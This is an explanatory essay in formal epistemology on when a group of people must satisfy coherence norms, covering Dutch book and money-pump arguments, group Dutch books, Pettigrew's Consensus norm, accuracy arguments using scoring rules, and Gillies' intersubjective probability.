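# When a group of agents counts as one rational agent for coherence norms

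## What does coherence ask of an agent, and why ask it of a group?

Coherence norms are standards of rationality for degrees of belief and for preferences. They concern only how a person's beliefs and wants fit together, not what the person should believe or want. Degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability and change in an orderly way as evidence comes in, and preferences should not be circular. The best-known arguments for the norms on belief go back to Frank Ramsey's and Bruno de Finetti's work on the foundations of probability in the 1920s and 1930s. These arguments show that anyone who breaks the norms will consider some series of bets acceptable even though it is certain to leave them worse off.

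Philosophers usually state coherence norms for a single agent. But several people taken together, such as a married couple or two departments of a company, can also face a guaranteed loss. People don't have to agree about everything, but some disagreements look like mistakes that somebody ought to have caught, and it is not obvious what sets those cases apart. The neutral term *plurality* refers to several agents, or one person at several times, considered together without assuming that they form one agent.

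### Credences and bets

A *credence* is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. Someone who is 60% confident that a rover will land on Mars has a credence of 0.6 in the landing. Theorists use bets to connect credences to choices. Suppose a ticket pays $100, called the stake, if the rover lands and nothing if it doesn't. Ben's fair price for the ticket is the price at which he would be equally willing to buy or sell it. If that price is $60, his *betting quotient*, the price as a share of the stake, is 0.6.

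The arguments assume that credence and betting quotient match, because a 60% chance of $100 has an expected value of $60. This is an idealization, and Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives two reasons why real people depart from it. Most people value a second million less than the first, and buying some bets changes the buyer's credence in the proposition being bet on. For example, a woman who is nearly certain that she will buy no bets today should not pay close to £1 for a ticket that pays £1 if she buys none. So it is best to imagine an agent who cares only about money, values each extra dollar equally, and bets only on matters that the betting does not affect.

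The laws of probability come down to three axioms: no credence is below 0, a tautology has credence 1, and when two propositions cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other is true equals the sum of the credences in each. For example, an agent who obeys these axioms is never more confident that a rover will land than that it will launch. The rover can land only if it launches, so the credence that it launches equals the credence that it lands plus the credence that it launches without landing, which is at least 0.

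### A book against one person

Easwaran and Stern, in *Diachronic and Interpersonal Coherence*, give an example set in 2018, in which three friends, here called Ada, Ben and Cleo, are discussing NASA's plan to launch the Perseverance rover in 2020. Ada has credence 0.4 that the rover will launch and 0.3 that it will land. Cleo's credences are 0.9 and 0.6. Ben agrees with Ada about the launch, at 0.4, and with Cleo about the landing, at 0.6. Ada and Cleo disagree widely, but each is coherent. Ben is incoherent because he is more confident that the rover will land than that it will launch, though it can't land without launching.

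A bookmaker can exploit this with two bets. First, she pays Ben $45 for a promise to pay her $100 if the rover launches. Ben's credence in a launch is 0.4, so he expects the promise to cost him $40 and thinks he is $5 ahead. Then she charges him $55 for a ticket that pays $100 if the rover lands. Ben values the ticket at $60, so he again thinks he is $5 ahead.

| What happens | Launch bet | Landing bet | Total |
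|---|---|---|---|
| The rover launches and lands | −$55 | +$45 | −$10 |
| The rover launches but does not land | −$55 | −$55 | −$110 |
| The rover does not launch | +$45 | −$55 | −$10 |

The package is worth $10 to Ben according to his credences, but he will lose at least $10. A *Dutch book* is a set of bets like this, each acceptable to whoever takes it, that together lose money whatever happens.

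For every breach of the three axioms, a similar set of bets guarantees a loss, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* works through the breaches one at a time. The argument for coherence also needs the converse, which is roughly that if a person's betting quotients obey the axioms, no finite set of bets at those quotients guarantees a loss. If coherent people ran the same risk, the risk would be no reason to be coherent. R. Sherman Lehman and John Kemeny independently proved the converse in 1955. A second family of arguments reaches the same axioms by replacing the money with a scoring rule, which measures how far credences are from the truth.

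### Learning and preferring

The axioms cover credences held at one time. The usual norm for changing them is *conditionalization*, which plays a part in virtually every scientific use of Bayesian decision theory, according to *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016). When an agent learns E and nothing more, her new credence in any proposition A should equal her old credence in A given E, which is P(A and E) divided by P(E). Ada gave 0.4 to the launch and 0.3 to the landing, so when she learns that the rover has launched, her credence in a landing should rise to 0.3/0.4, or 0.75.

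Suppose Ada's credence in a landing goes to 0.5 after the launch instead. Before the launch, she would have paid $75 for a ticket worth $100 if the rover lands, with her money back if it never launched. After the launch, she will accept $50 for promising someone else $100 if it lands. If she makes both bets, she loses $25 whether or not the rover lands, and a small side bet on the launch ensures that she also loses money if the rover never launches. This result is weaker than the one about the axioms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, drawing on Bas van Fraassen, points out that the bookmaker can plan these bets only if Ada has settled in advance on her deviant way of updating. The argument therefore shows at most that she shouldn't have such a plan.

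A separate argument, the *money pump*, applies to preferences. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) imagines an academic in 1955 who prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate professorship at $5,500, prefers the associate post to an assistant professorship at $6,000, and prefers the assistant post to the full one. He starts with an offer of the full professorship. He pays the dean $20 to swap it for the assistant post, another $20 to swap that for the associate post, and a third $20 to get the full professorship back, so he ends up with his original offer and $60 less.

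One could object that an academic who saw all three offers coming would stop after the first. Gustafsson grants this and changes the order of the offers. The dean first offers the full professorship for a small fee, and if the academic accepts, the offers end. If he declines, the dean offers the associate post, and if he declines that, the assistant post. If he declines all three, he keeps the full professorship for free. But the academic, looking ahead, knows that at the last step he would take the assistant post over the full one. So at the second step he would take the associate post over the assistant one. His choice at the first step is therefore between the full professorship with a fee and the associate post, and he pays the fee, even though he knew all the offers in advance and could have kept the full professorship for free by declining them.

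### What the loss is evidence of

Ben has no practical reason to fear bookmakers, because nobody both knows his credences and can force him to bet on them. His incoherence could even make him money. If a bookmaker sold him a launch ticket at his fair price of $40 and paid him his fair price of $60 for a promise to pay $100 if there was a landing, Ben would gain at least $20 whatever happened. Alan Hájek calls the matching argument for incoherence the "Czech Book", and he stops it from cancelling the original argument by letting the agent accept favourable bets as well as exactly fair ones. Even so, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, an incoherent person may end up winning, so the mere possibility of loss cannot be what is wrong with incoherence.

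Defenders of the argument reply that the loss is only a symptom of a problem with the beliefs. Ramsey's complaint was that a person who broke the laws of probability would choose differently depending on how the options were put to him. Christensen (1996), in *Dutch Book Arguments De-Pragmatized*, argues that the problem doesn't depend on actual choices. On his account, a credence *sanctions* certain bets as fair, other things being equal, even if the person who holds it dislikes risk and would never place them. If a single set of beliefs sanctions every bet in a set, and anyone can work out in advance that those bets together must lose however the world turns out, as we can for Ben without knowing anything about rockets, then the beliefs themselves are defective, much as contradictory beliefs are.

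Schwarz argues from the bets to the beliefs by imagining a twin of Ben who has exactly Ben's credences, wants only money, and always picks the option with the highest expected value. The twin takes both bets. Deliberately accepting an avoidable sure loss is irrational for someone who wants only money, so something about the twin must be at fault. His desires are peculiar but consistent, and his way of choosing is correct. The fault must therefore lie in his credences, which are the same as Ben's.

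Schwarz acknowledges that the argument has many premises. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is doubtful that anyone has shown the fault to lie in the beliefs alone, because the loss comes from beliefs together with a way of valuing options. Some incoherent people also seem perfectly sensible, such as someone who is less than certain of Fermat's Last Theorem because they have never heard that it was proved. The Encyclopedia concludes more modestly that, given the assumed link between credences and the evaluation of options, incoherence is a defect in how the agent evaluates options.

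The modest conclusion is enough for the question about groups. The condition that matters for that question is that all the bets are acceptable from a single point of view, as the bets against Ben are. Christensen's bolder conclusion shares this condition. If different bets are acceptable only to different people, there may be no single set of beliefs that has the defect.

### Three claims about a group

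As Easwaran and Stern remark, for each of Ben's credences, some rational person shares it. Ada also has credence 0.4 in the launch, and Cleo also has credence 0.6 in the landing. So the bookmaker can instead make the launch bet with Ada and the landing bet with Cleo, at the same prices, and each accepts for the reason Ben did. Ada and Cleo still lose $10 or $110 in total, although neither has credences that break the axioms.

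It is tempting to go straight from this to the verdict that the pair is irrational. But that verdict runs together three claims:

1. The plurality is sure to lose.
2. The plurality is open to criticism for losing.
3. The plurality is an agent.

Of the three claims, only the sure loss follows from the two bets. It is a matter of arithmetic, so it holds whatever the relationship between Ada and Cleo.

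Suppose that Ada and Cleo are strangers, one in Lisbon and the other in Osaka, each betting her own money. If the rover launches and lands, Cleo is $45 richer and Ada $55 poorer. If it never launches, Ada is $45 richer and Cleo $55 poorer. In both of these cases one of them wins and the other loses, but each made a bet that was reasonable from her own point of view. Their combined loss is $10, but nobody except the bookmaker has any reason to add their results together. It is hard to say who should have acted differently, since Ada had no reason to care what Cleo was buying. Where people have no shared interest, Easwaran and Stern write, "there is no clear group to have been irrational". So the pair is sure to lose money, but it is not at fault, and nobody would call it an agent.

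Now suppose Ada and Cleo run two trading desks at one firm and bet the firm's money, with the same bets and credences as before. This time the $10 comes out of one account, and the owners who collect Cleo's winnings also pay for Ada's losses. They could fairly ask why nobody compared the two desks' positions. Criticism is much more natural here than it was with the strangers.

Even so, the table of payoffs alone doesn't justify the criticism. If checking each desk's bets against the other's would cost the firm $50 a day, and clashes like this one are rare and small, then accepting an occasional sure loss of $10 is sensible policy and the firm has done nothing wrong. A similar point appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy about single bettors, for whom a small sure loss can be better than the chance of a greater one.

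Even a sound complaint may be against the manager who never had the desks talk to each other, and that complaint doesn't require a view on whether the firm is an agent. The common account doesn't settle whether the firm is an agent either. Two flatmates who share a jar of grocery money can lose from it in the same way, and a friend can tell them they have been silly without supposing that the pair is a third agent. A firm, unlike the flatmates, may well have beliefs and aims beyond those of the people who work there, but the loss doesn't show that it does, because the desks would lose the same $10 either way.

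## What does a group lose when its members disagree?

The two trading desks lost money because Ada thought a launch unlikely while Cleo thought a landing likely. Disagreement about a single proposition has the same effect, with simpler bets. Ryder (1981), in *Consequences of a Simple Extension of the Dutch Book Argument*, used such a disagreement to extend the Dutch book from one person to two.

Ada's credence that the rover will launch is 0.4, and Cleo's is 0.9. A bookmaker trades tickets that require the seller to pay the holder $100 if the rover launches. She buys one from Ada for $40 and sells one to Cleo for $90. Each price is fair given the bettor's own credence.

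| What happens | Ada | Cleo | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rover launches | −$60 | +$10 | −$50 |
| The rover does not launch | +$40 | −$90 | −$50 |

If there is a launch, Cleo collects what Ada has to pay, so the tickets cancel and the pair loses the difference in price. In general, if one member has credence p in a proposition and another has a higher credence q, a bookmaker can buy a bet on it from the first at p and sell the same bet to the second at q. This costs the pair q − p per unit of stake, whether or not the proposition is true. The bookmaker can also offer better than fair prices, as she did with Ben. If she pays Ada $45 and charges Cleo $85, Ada and Cleo each expect to gain $5, but the pair still loses $40.

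Richard Pettigrew's blog series *Should we agree?* (2022) explains why anyone who accepts the Dutch book argument against one incoherent person should expect it to work against people who disagree. A person can lose money by having different credences in two logically equivalent propositions. Two people with different credences in a single proposition are in the same position, because every proposition is logically equivalent to itself. Any method of exploiting the one person therefore also works on the pair.

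### The Consensus norm

A group can face such a loss even when no two members have an opinion about the same thing. In Pettigrew's example, one person has credence 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and another has credence 0.8 that it will be both rainy and windy. A bookmaker can exploit them as she did the trading desks, by buying a rain ticket from the first and selling a rain-and-wind ticket to the second, because the rain ticket pays out whenever the rain-and-wind ticket does.

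Pettigrew therefore states the norm more broadly than usual. A person's *agenda* is the set of propositions in which she has a credence. *Consensus*, a name he takes from Matthew Kopec, requires that a single probability function, covering every proposition on any member's agenda, match each member's credences on her own agenda. For a group of one, this only requires that her credences obey the probability axioms. In larger groups, it allows members to specialize. For example, one member can have credence 0.6 that it will rain while another has credence 0.3 that it will both rain and be windy. Together they satisfy Consensus, although neither could have worked out the other's credence from her own.

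*Should we agree?* proves that a group violates Consensus if and only if there is a set of bets, each acceptable to the member who takes it, that together lose the group money for certain.

The formal version, which generalizes a result of de Finetti's, is geometrical. Write all the members' credences in one long list, c, one member after another. Then, for every logically consistent way the propositions could turn out, write a list v of the same length, with a 1 for each truth and a 0 for each falsehood. The *convex hull* of these truth lists is the set of all their weighted averages. The group satisfies Consensus exactly when c lies in the hull, which means that

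c = Σ λ(v) · v, where every weight λ(v) is at least 0 and the weights sum to 1.

The weights are the probabilities of the different ways things could turn out. A proposition's probability is the total weight of the cases in which it is true, which equals the weighted average of its 1s and 0s.

When two people have credences in the same proposition, the truth lists are (1, 1) and (0, 0). The hull is the line segment between them, where the two credences are equal, so Ada and Cleo's credences, (0.4, 0.9), are off it. If one person has a credence in rain and the other in rain-and-wind, the truth lists are (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 0). The hull is then a triangle in which the second number is never higher than the first, so (0.6, 0.8) is outside it.

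If c is outside the hull, some plane separates it from all the truth lists. The bookmaker can use the tilt of that plane to choose a stake S for each credence such that Σ c·S is greater than Σ v·S for every truth list v. (A negative stake means that the member sells the ticket.) The first sum is what the members think the bets are worth, and the second is what the bets pay. So the bookmaker can charge each member slightly less than the member thinks the bet is worth and still take in more than she will ever pay out. If c is inside the hull, she can't do this, because what the members think the bets are worth is then a weighted average of the possible payouts. At least one payout is as high as that average, which is more than the members paid.

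### Counting accuracy instead of money

These betting arguments will not persuade someone who thinks the point of a belief is to be true. But the arguments that use a scoring rule instead of money also extend to groups. The best-known rule, the Brier score, is the squared difference between a credence and the truth value, which is 1 for a true proposition and 0 for a false one. A credence of x has an inaccuracy of (1 − x)² if the proposition is true and x² if it is false, and lower scores are better.

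Suppose Cleo has become gloomier, and her credence in the launch is now 0.6, while Ada's is still 0.4. If the rover launches, Ada's inaccuracy is 0.36 and Cleo's is 0.16, for a total of 0.52. If it doesn't launch, the two numbers swap and the total is still 0.52. If both had a credence of 0.5, each would score 0.25 either way, for a total of 0.50. So they can work out, before knowing whether the rover will launch, that agreeing on 0.5 would lower their total inaccuracy.

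Under the Brier score, meeting halfway always lowers the total inaccuracy by half the square of the gap between the two credences. The reduction here is 0.02, and it would have been 0.125 with Cleo's old credence of 0.9. Smaller steps also help. Credences of 0.45 and 0.55 give a total of 0.505 whether the proposition is true or false. Kopec (2012) concluded in *We Ought to Agree* that any group whose members disagree can become more accurate by averaging their credences.

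Only some agreements are sure to be less inaccurate than the disagreement. For example, if Ada and Cleo both settled on 0.1 and the rover launched, their total inaccuracy would be 1.62.

Sarah Moss argued in 2011 that two people with the same scoring rule should settle on a shared credence by splitting the difference. Ada and Cleo each expect a given shared credence to be inaccurate by some amount, and Moss picks the credence with the lowest average expected inaccuracy. For credences of 0.4 and 0.6, that average is the same as the inaccuracy expected by someone at 0.5, who expects 0.5 to do best. Easwaran and Stern, who discuss her argument, don't think a group has to negotiate in this way, and the guarantee of greater accuracy doesn't require it. When the credences are 0.4 and 0.9, any shared credence from 0.57 to 0.69 is more accurate than the original pair whether or not the rover launches.

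A sceptic might suspect that all this comes from squaring the gap. If inaccuracy were just the gap itself, 0.4 and 0.6 would total 1 in either case, and so would 0.5 and 0.5. Agreement would gain nothing. In *On the Accuracy of Group Credences* (2016), Pettigrew excludes this measure because it is not *strictly proper*. A rule is strictly proper if a person with any credence p expects p to be less inaccurate than every alternative. Writing s(1, x) and s(0, x) for the inaccuracy of x when the proposition is true and when it is false, the quantity

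p · s(1, x) + (1 − p) · s(0, x)

must be lowest at x = p and nowhere else. The plain gap fails badly. Cleo, at 0.6, expects her own credence to have an inaccuracy of 0.48 and a credence of 1 to have an inaccuracy of only 0.40. If she wanted to be accurate by this measure, she should become certain of the launch without learning anything new.

Pettigrew supports the requirement with an argument from James Joyce. For any credence p, there is some evidence that makes p the only rational credence, such as learning that the objective chance is p. If someone with that evidence expected another credence to be at least as accurate, she could switch to it with no loss of expected accuracy, but switching would plainly be irrational. Pettigrew acknowledges that the argument assumes the evidence permits only one credence, which is hard to dispute when the chance is known.

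Kopec assumed in his proof that every strictly proper rule is convex, which for inaccuracy means that the midpoint of two credences is never more inaccurate than the two credences are on average. Pettigrew observes in *Should we agree?* that the spherical score, a well-known rule, is strictly proper but not convex. It gives a credence x in a true proposition an accuracy of x/√(x² + (1 − x)²). For a false proposition, the numerator is 1 − x.

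Take two people whose credences in a true proposition are 0.1 and 0.3. Their spherical accuracies add up to about 0.504, and if they average their credences the total drops to 0.485. So averaging isn't always safe. Agreement is still sure to help them, though, if they choose a slightly different place to meet. At a shared credence of 0.21, the total is 0.514 if the proposition is true, and if it is false the total rises from 1.913 to 1.933. (Easwaran and Stern's version of the argument also assumes convexity, and their remark that all standard scoring rules satisfy it is a bit too generous.)

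Pettigrew's own proof covers every continuous, strictly proper rule, including for groups that break Consensus without sharing a proposition. The idea is easiest to see with the Brier score, which measures the group's total inaccuracy as the squared distance from its list of credences c to the list of actual truth values. If c is outside the convex hull, moving it to the nearest point of the hull brings it closer to every point in the hull, because the hull is convex. Those points include every truth list, so total inaccuracy falls however the world turns out. Other rules replace squared distance with another Bregman divergence, but the same method works.

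The pair with credences of 0.6 for rain and 0.8 for rain and wind would move to 0.7 for both. Their total inaccuracy would fall from 0.20 to 0.18 if there is rain and wind, from 0.80 to 0.58 if there is rain but no wind, and from 1.00 to 0.98 if there is no rain. A group that already satisfies Consensus cannot improve in this way.

### The trouble with a single set of bets

Pettigrew proves the betting theorem, but he doesn't think the sure-loss argument works for either individuals or groups. In *Should we agree?* he objects that it judges credences by how they do in one specially chosen series of decisions. The same credences might do well enough in another series to make up for the loss. Reversing the bets against Ada and Cleo, for example, would give them a sure profit, just as with Ben.

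Another difficulty arises only for groups. The argument assumes that a member will take any bet that her credence makes attractive, but *A Dutch Book for Group Decision-Making?* (Bovens and Rabinowicz 2009) describes a case where she shouldn't. Three players sit in the dark, each wearing a hat whose colour, black or white, was decided by a separate toss of a fair coin. The chance that the hats are not all the same colour is 3/4, so any player would pay $3 for a ticket that pays $4 if the colours are mixed. When the light goes on, each player sees the other two hats but not her own. At least one player must see two matching hats. Her credence that the colours are mixed falls to 1/2, so she would now sell the same kind of ticket for $2. A bookmaker who sells the first ticket for $3 and buys the second for $2 makes $1 whatever the colours are.

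But a careful player wouldn't offer to sell the bet. If the hats are mixed, she is the only one who sees a matching pair, so she will get the bet and lose $2. If the hats all match, all three players see a matching pair and might volunteer. If they all do and the bookmaker picks one at random, she has a one-in-three chance of winning $2. Bovens and Rabinowicz conclude that she should stay quiet whether she cares about her own winnings or the group's. The bookmaker's profit depended on her treating volunteering for the bet as if it were the same as making it.

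Pettigrew replaces the sure-loss argument with one that builds on work by Mark Schervish and Ben Levinstein. He considers every decision the members might face, works out what each member would choose given her credence, and averages the payoffs, weighting each decision by how likely the members are to face it.

Suppose Ada and Cleo will each get one chance to buy a ticket that pays $1 if the rover launches. The price is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $1, and each of them buys if it is below her credence. Someone with credence x then gains x − x²/2 on average if the rover launches, and loses x²/2 on average if it doesn't. With credences of 0.4 and 0.6, the pair can expect to gain 74 cents in total if the rover launches and lose 26 cents if it doesn't. With credences of 0.5 each, they can expect to gain 75 cents or lose 25 cents, so they do a cent better on average by agreeing, whether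 or not the rover launches.

The extra cent comes from buying tickets at lower prices. When Ada and Cleo disagree, Cleo buys tickets that cost between 50 and 60 cents, while Ada turns down tickets that cost between 40 and 50. When they agree on 0.5, Cleo stops buying the more expensive tickets and Ada starts buying the cheaper ones, which are worth the same.

Apart from a constant, each of these average payoffs equals minus one half of the Brier score, which is the squared gap between credence and truth. Different assumptions about which prices are likely lead to different scoring rules, and Schervish and Levinstein show that under some natural assumptions the result is always continuous and strictly proper. Pettigrew can then reuse the accuracy theorem. If a group violates Consensus, its members could have other credences that satisfy it and that give the group a higher total payoff, averaged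 over the decisions they might face, however the world turns out.

This argument is better than the one it replaces because it counts the lucky decisions along with the unlucky ones. But it depends on which decisions are likely to come up. If every ticket on offer costs either 20 or 80 cents, credences of 0.4 and 0.6 lead to the same purchases, so the disagreement loses no money. The guarantee also concerns averages, so a pair that disagrees may do better on a particular day than one that agrees.

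In *Should we agree?*, Pettigrew limits the practical and accuracy arguments to groups that aim at their members' total payoff or total accuracy and have some way to reach agreement. A different norm applies to members who gather evidence separately and can't pool it. In *A New Group Dutch Book Argument*, Kopec (2017) repairs an earlier betting argument by Donald Gillies, but he also accepts that the resulting norms apply to fewer groups than Gillies had in mind.

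### Trading one person's accuracy for another's

Agreement improves the group's total accuracy, but it may make one member less accurate. When Ada and Cleo move to 0.5 and the rover launches, Ada's inaccuracy falls from 0.36 to 0.25, but Cleo's rises from 0.16 to 0.25. In ethics, many people object to adding up welfare across persons because a benefit to one person doesn't compensate another for a loss. The same objection seems to apply to adding up accuracy.

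By Cleo's own estimate, moving from a credence of 0.6 to 0.5 would raise her expected inaccuracy from 0.24 to 0.25. She still expects the pair to gain if both move to 0.5, since their expected total inaccuracy would fall from 0.52 to 0.50. She would prefer that Ada move to 0.6, which would lower the expected total to 0.48, and Ada would likewise prefer that Cleo adopt her credence. Kopec uses his consensus result in *We Ought to Agree* to sketch how rational norms for individuals and rational norms for groups can require conflicting behaviour from the same people. Cleo seems to be in that position, because if 0.6 is the right response to her evidence, she has no reason of her own to give it up.

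Easwaran and Stern answer the objection with a similar trade within a single person, which they take from Selim Berker. Ben, who has credence 0.4 in the launch and 0.6 in the landing, would be more accurate overall with 0.5 in both. But if the rover launches and lands, that change makes his credence in the landing less accurate in exchange for a more accurate credence in the launch. Berker concludes that we should give up all arguments that derive norms of belief from the goal of accuracy. Easwaran and Stern would rather keep the arguments and accept the trades. A person can accept them because she sees her credences in different propositions as parts of one inquiry, and a group can accept them if its members see their credences the same way. Easwaran and Stern also point out that a well-known accuracy argument for conditionalization, by Ray Briggs and Pettigrew, already sums accuracy across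 a person's earlier and later selves.

The reply answers the claim that such trades are never legitimate, but it gives Cleo no reason to make one if she doesn't regard Ada's beliefs as part of her own project.

Even a group with one project might not want to add up its members' scores. Dunn (2021), in *Group Epistemic Value*, imagines two vaccine laboratories, each with ten equally knowledgeable members. The first laboratory's members specialize in different areas, while the second's all know exactly the same things. Adding up the members' scores gives both laboratories the same total, although there is a good sense in which the first knows more. Merging the members' beliefs before scoring them can capture that difference, but it loses others. If a predator is nearby, a group in which nine of ten animals believe so is better off than one in which eight do, yet the merged belief is the same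 in both. Dunn proves two impossibility theorems about measures of group epistemic value, though he defends one measure that scores the members first.

The example of the laboratories is a limited objection to Consensus, because Pettigrew's theorem compares credences for a fixed set of people with fixed agendas, so breadth of knowledge never changes. The choice to add up the members' inaccuracies matters more. A group that cared only about how accurate its most accurate member was should prefer to disagree. If two members have credences of 0.4 and 0.6, one of them is sure to have an inaccuracy of 0.16, whereas if both have 0.5, each has an inaccuracy of 0.25.

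### Does inquiry need disagreement?

A scientific community may be a group of roughly that kind, since laboratories soon learn of each other's discoveries. Philosophers of science, including Philip Kitcher, Ryan Muldoon and Kevin Zollman, have argued that diversity helps a community find the truth. If everyone favours the same theory and works on it, nobody gathers the evidence that might have vindicated a rival.

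But people can do different work without having different beliefs. Suppose ten researchers have two methods for solving a problem, and exactly one of the methods can succeed. All ten have credence 0.7 in the first method and 0.3 in the second, and each researcher who works on the right method has an independent one-in-two chance of solving the problem. If all ten work on the first method, the chance that at least one succeeds is just under 70%. If six work on the first and four on the second, it is 97%, so their shared credences give them a reason to divide the work.

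But four of the ten researchers then have to work on a method they think will probably fail. If each researcher pursues the method she finds most promising, all ten will choose the same one when they agree, but when they disagree they will spread out across methods without anyone having to organize it.

Easwaran and Stern suggest that supposition could serve the same purpose as disagreement. The four could suppose, in their own research, that the rival method works, and return to the shared credences when the group makes a decision together. They also say that one might separate the "institutional credences" on which a group acts from its members' private ones, though they doubt that the two are as distinct as they sound. They note that their view already leaves room for some diversity, because a person who belongs to several groups may be unable to cohere with all of them at once. They admit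 that they have no clear idea how to weigh the case for diversity against the case for coherence.

Part of the difficulty is that the theorems behind Consensus compare the credences members could have now and leave out what they would later discover. A group might accept an extra 0.02 of inaccuracy today to get evidence it would otherwise never collect. Whether it has to accept that inaccuracy depends on whether people can work well for years on an idea they suppose to be true without believing it.

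## What is Gillies' condition of common interest?

The theorem about Consensus applies to any people whose credences don't fit together, including the strangers in Lisbon and Osaka. Criticizing a group's members for failing to agree is fair only if something more is true of the group. In 1991 the philosopher of science Donald Gillies extended the Dutch book argument to social groups, but only to those that meet two conditions. *Should we agree?* reports that the members must have a shared purpose and good lines of communication. The shared purpose is the condition of *common interest*, and it matters because it gives each member a reason to care when the group loses.

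### From one bettor to a group

In *The subjective theory*, a chapter of *Philosophical Theories of Probability* (2000), Gillies measures belief with a bet. A psychologist wants to know how strongly a man believes that some event E will happen. He names a betting quotient q, and then she chooses the stake S. He pays her qS, and she pays him S if E happens. She may choose a negative stake, which puts him on the other side of the bet. He names q without knowing which side he will be on, so he has no obvious reason to set it above or below his real degree of belief. Gillies compares him to a dealer who must quote a price for BP shares without knowing whether the customer wants to buy or sell.

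If the psychologist bets with two people who name different quotients for E, she can give them opposite stakes and inflict the sure loss that Ryder described. With Gillies' two conditions added, Ryder's result becomes an argument about what the pair should do:

1. If the members name different quotients for the same event, an opponent can make the group lose for certain.
2. The members share a purpose, so each has a reason to prevent a loss to the group.
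3. They can communicate, so they are able to settle on one quotient.
4. They should therefore settle on one quotient for each event, and the quotients they settle on should obey the probability axioms.

The end of step 4 relies on the older argument about a single bettor. If Ada and Cleo both adopted Ben's credences, they would agree about everything, but a bookmaker could still take their money. If their shared betting quotients also obey the probability axioms, the pair bets as one coherent person would.

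When a group agrees on a quotient, Gillies calls it an *intersubjective* or *consensus* probability. *Gillies' Philosophical Theories of Probability, Chapter 8* (2014) summarizes the chapter in which he develops this idea and describes the range of probabilities he recognizes. At one end are fully objective probabilities, such as the chance that an atom will decay. Next are those that depend on human arrangements but show up as stable frequencies, as in games of chance. A single person's credences are at the other end, and intersubjective probabilities are next to them.

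This middle position responds to an earlier dispute about evidence. The economist John Maynard Keynes argued in 1921 that a body of evidence supports a hypothesis to a definite degree, which is the same for every rational person. Ramsey replied that he could not perceive any such relation and suspected that nobody else could either. Gillies agrees with Ramsey. On the subjective theory that Ramsey and de Finetti developed instead, reasonable people with the same evidence may have different credences. Gillies therefore says that people ought to agree because they have something to lose together, not because the evidence requires one answer.

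De Finetti used to have his students name betting quotients for Italian football matches. He invited the porter to join in, and the porter nearly always did best. Whenever two of them differed, somebody could have made a book against the class, but they had no reason to agree. Presumably each wanted to predict better than the others, and the exercise would have been pointless if they had all copied the porter.

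### What Gillies wanted a group's probability for

Gillies applied his idea mainly to confirmation theory, which studies how far evidence supports scientific hypotheses. He argued that its probabilities are best understood as intersubjective, both in Bayesian theories and in Karl Popper's rival theory of *corroboration*, which concerns how well a hypothesis has stood up to tests. *Intersubjective corroboration* (Rowbottom 2008) explains why this might help Popper. Popper took the probabilities in his formulas to be logical ones like Keynes's, but he did not show how to find their values. If they are instead one scientist's credences, what counts as impressive evidence may depend on whim. Rowbottom thinks that using a group's probability partly answers this worry. He also prefers corroboration to Bayesian confirmation because he sees more room for principled agreement about the factors that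 go into it.

A group can also agree on a whim. *The indispensability of intersubjective probability* (Rowbottom, 2010) gives a better reason to trust its judgement: people who discuss a question can correct each other's errors and draw on more background knowledge. This reason is separate from the Dutch book argument, because the bookmaker's profit disappears as soon as the members name the same number, even if they chose it at random.

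An argument about bets is also hard to apply to confirmation theory. In *The subjective theory*, Gillies himself says that betting cannot measure someone's belief in a universal scientific law. It is hard to see how a bet on such a law could ever pay out, since one counterexample can refute the law but no number of successes can prove it. The group Dutch book argument therefore applies more easily to predictions, such as whether a particular trial will succeed, than to the theories behind them.

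The other application was to economics. According to *Gillies’ Philosophical Theories of Probability, Chapter 9* (2014), Gillies thinks objective probabilities suit the natural sciences and probabilities that measure belief suit the social sciences. One of his reasons is that people in an economy react to what others do or are likely to do, so their actions are not independent.

Gillies and Grazia Ietto-Gillies used intersubjective probability to interpret Keynes's later account of investment. Keynes had written that there was no scientific basis for calculating things like the price of copper twenty years ahead. As Zappia (2021) describes their reading in *A Comment on Donald Gillies’s «Difficulties in the Logical Interpretation of Probability»*, investors form expectations about such things through social interaction that brings them to a consensus, rather than through rational assessment.

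Zappia doubts that this is all Keynes had in mind. Keynes also discussed professional investors who know that the market's consensus is flimsy and consider rejecting it. They need probabilities of their own, which a theory of the group's probability doesn't supply.

Such an investor also shows that a group can have an intersubjective probability without being obliged to have one. The investors in a market may well reach a consensus in their beliefs. But suppose one of them thinks the others have overvalued copper. If he sells, he keeps the profit, which may come at their expense, so it is hard to see why their combined losses should make him change his mind.

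### A husband, a wife and a bookmaker

David Christensen also published a group Dutch book in 1991, but he meant it as an objection. In his example, which Easwaran and Stern quote, he is out shopping with his wife. His credence in rain is 25% and hers is 50%. A bookmaker bets him $1 to his $3 that it will rain, and he accepts because he thinks dry weather is three times as likely as rain. The bookmaker then finds his wife and bets her $2 to $2 that it won't rain, which she also regards as fair.

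| What happens | Husband | Wife | Couple |
|---|---|---|---|
| It rains | −$3 | +$2 | −$1 |
| It does not rain | +$1 | −$2 | −$1 |

The couple loses $1 whether or not it rains. Neither spouse loses in both cases, because the wife gains if it rains and the husband gains if it doesn't.

Christensen's target was the betting argument for conditionalization, which combines a person's bets from before and after she learns something. He sees no relevant difference between this and combining a husband's and wife's bets. If a sure loss across two sets of credences proved irrationality, he and his wife would be irrational to disagree about the weather, but they plainly aren't. He concludes that arguments of this kind, including the one for conditionalization, prove too much.

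In *Group level interpretations of probability* (2013), Darrell Rowbottom accepts the comparison but rejects the conclusion. He finds it incredible that a couple could rationally keep making bets that "lose joint funds whatever happens" when they could easily talk first. He and his wife consult each other before either invests a significant sum of their shared money.

Rowbottom's couple repeatedly loses significant sums, while Christensen's loses a dollar once. One can think that the first couple is foolish and the second is not. Rowbottom claims only that practical rationality sometimes requires avoiding a group Dutch book. His reply therefore defeats the view that it never does, but Christensen can still say that there is no general requirement for spouses to agree.

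Easwaran and Stern take roughly this position, and they add that the same couple can be under pressure to agree at one moment and not at another. If the bookmaker approaches the spouses in the car park, their opinions about rain don't affect anything they are trying to do together, and couples don't usually need to prepare for bookmakers. Inside the shop, they are buying dinner for the evening before a holiday. She expects sun and buys strawberries and cheese for a picnic, while he expects rain and buys a roast to eat by the fire. They can eat only one of the meals, so they have wasted money whatever the weather. Their beliefs about rain were relevant to their shared purpose of buying dinner, and they could have pursued it better by talking.

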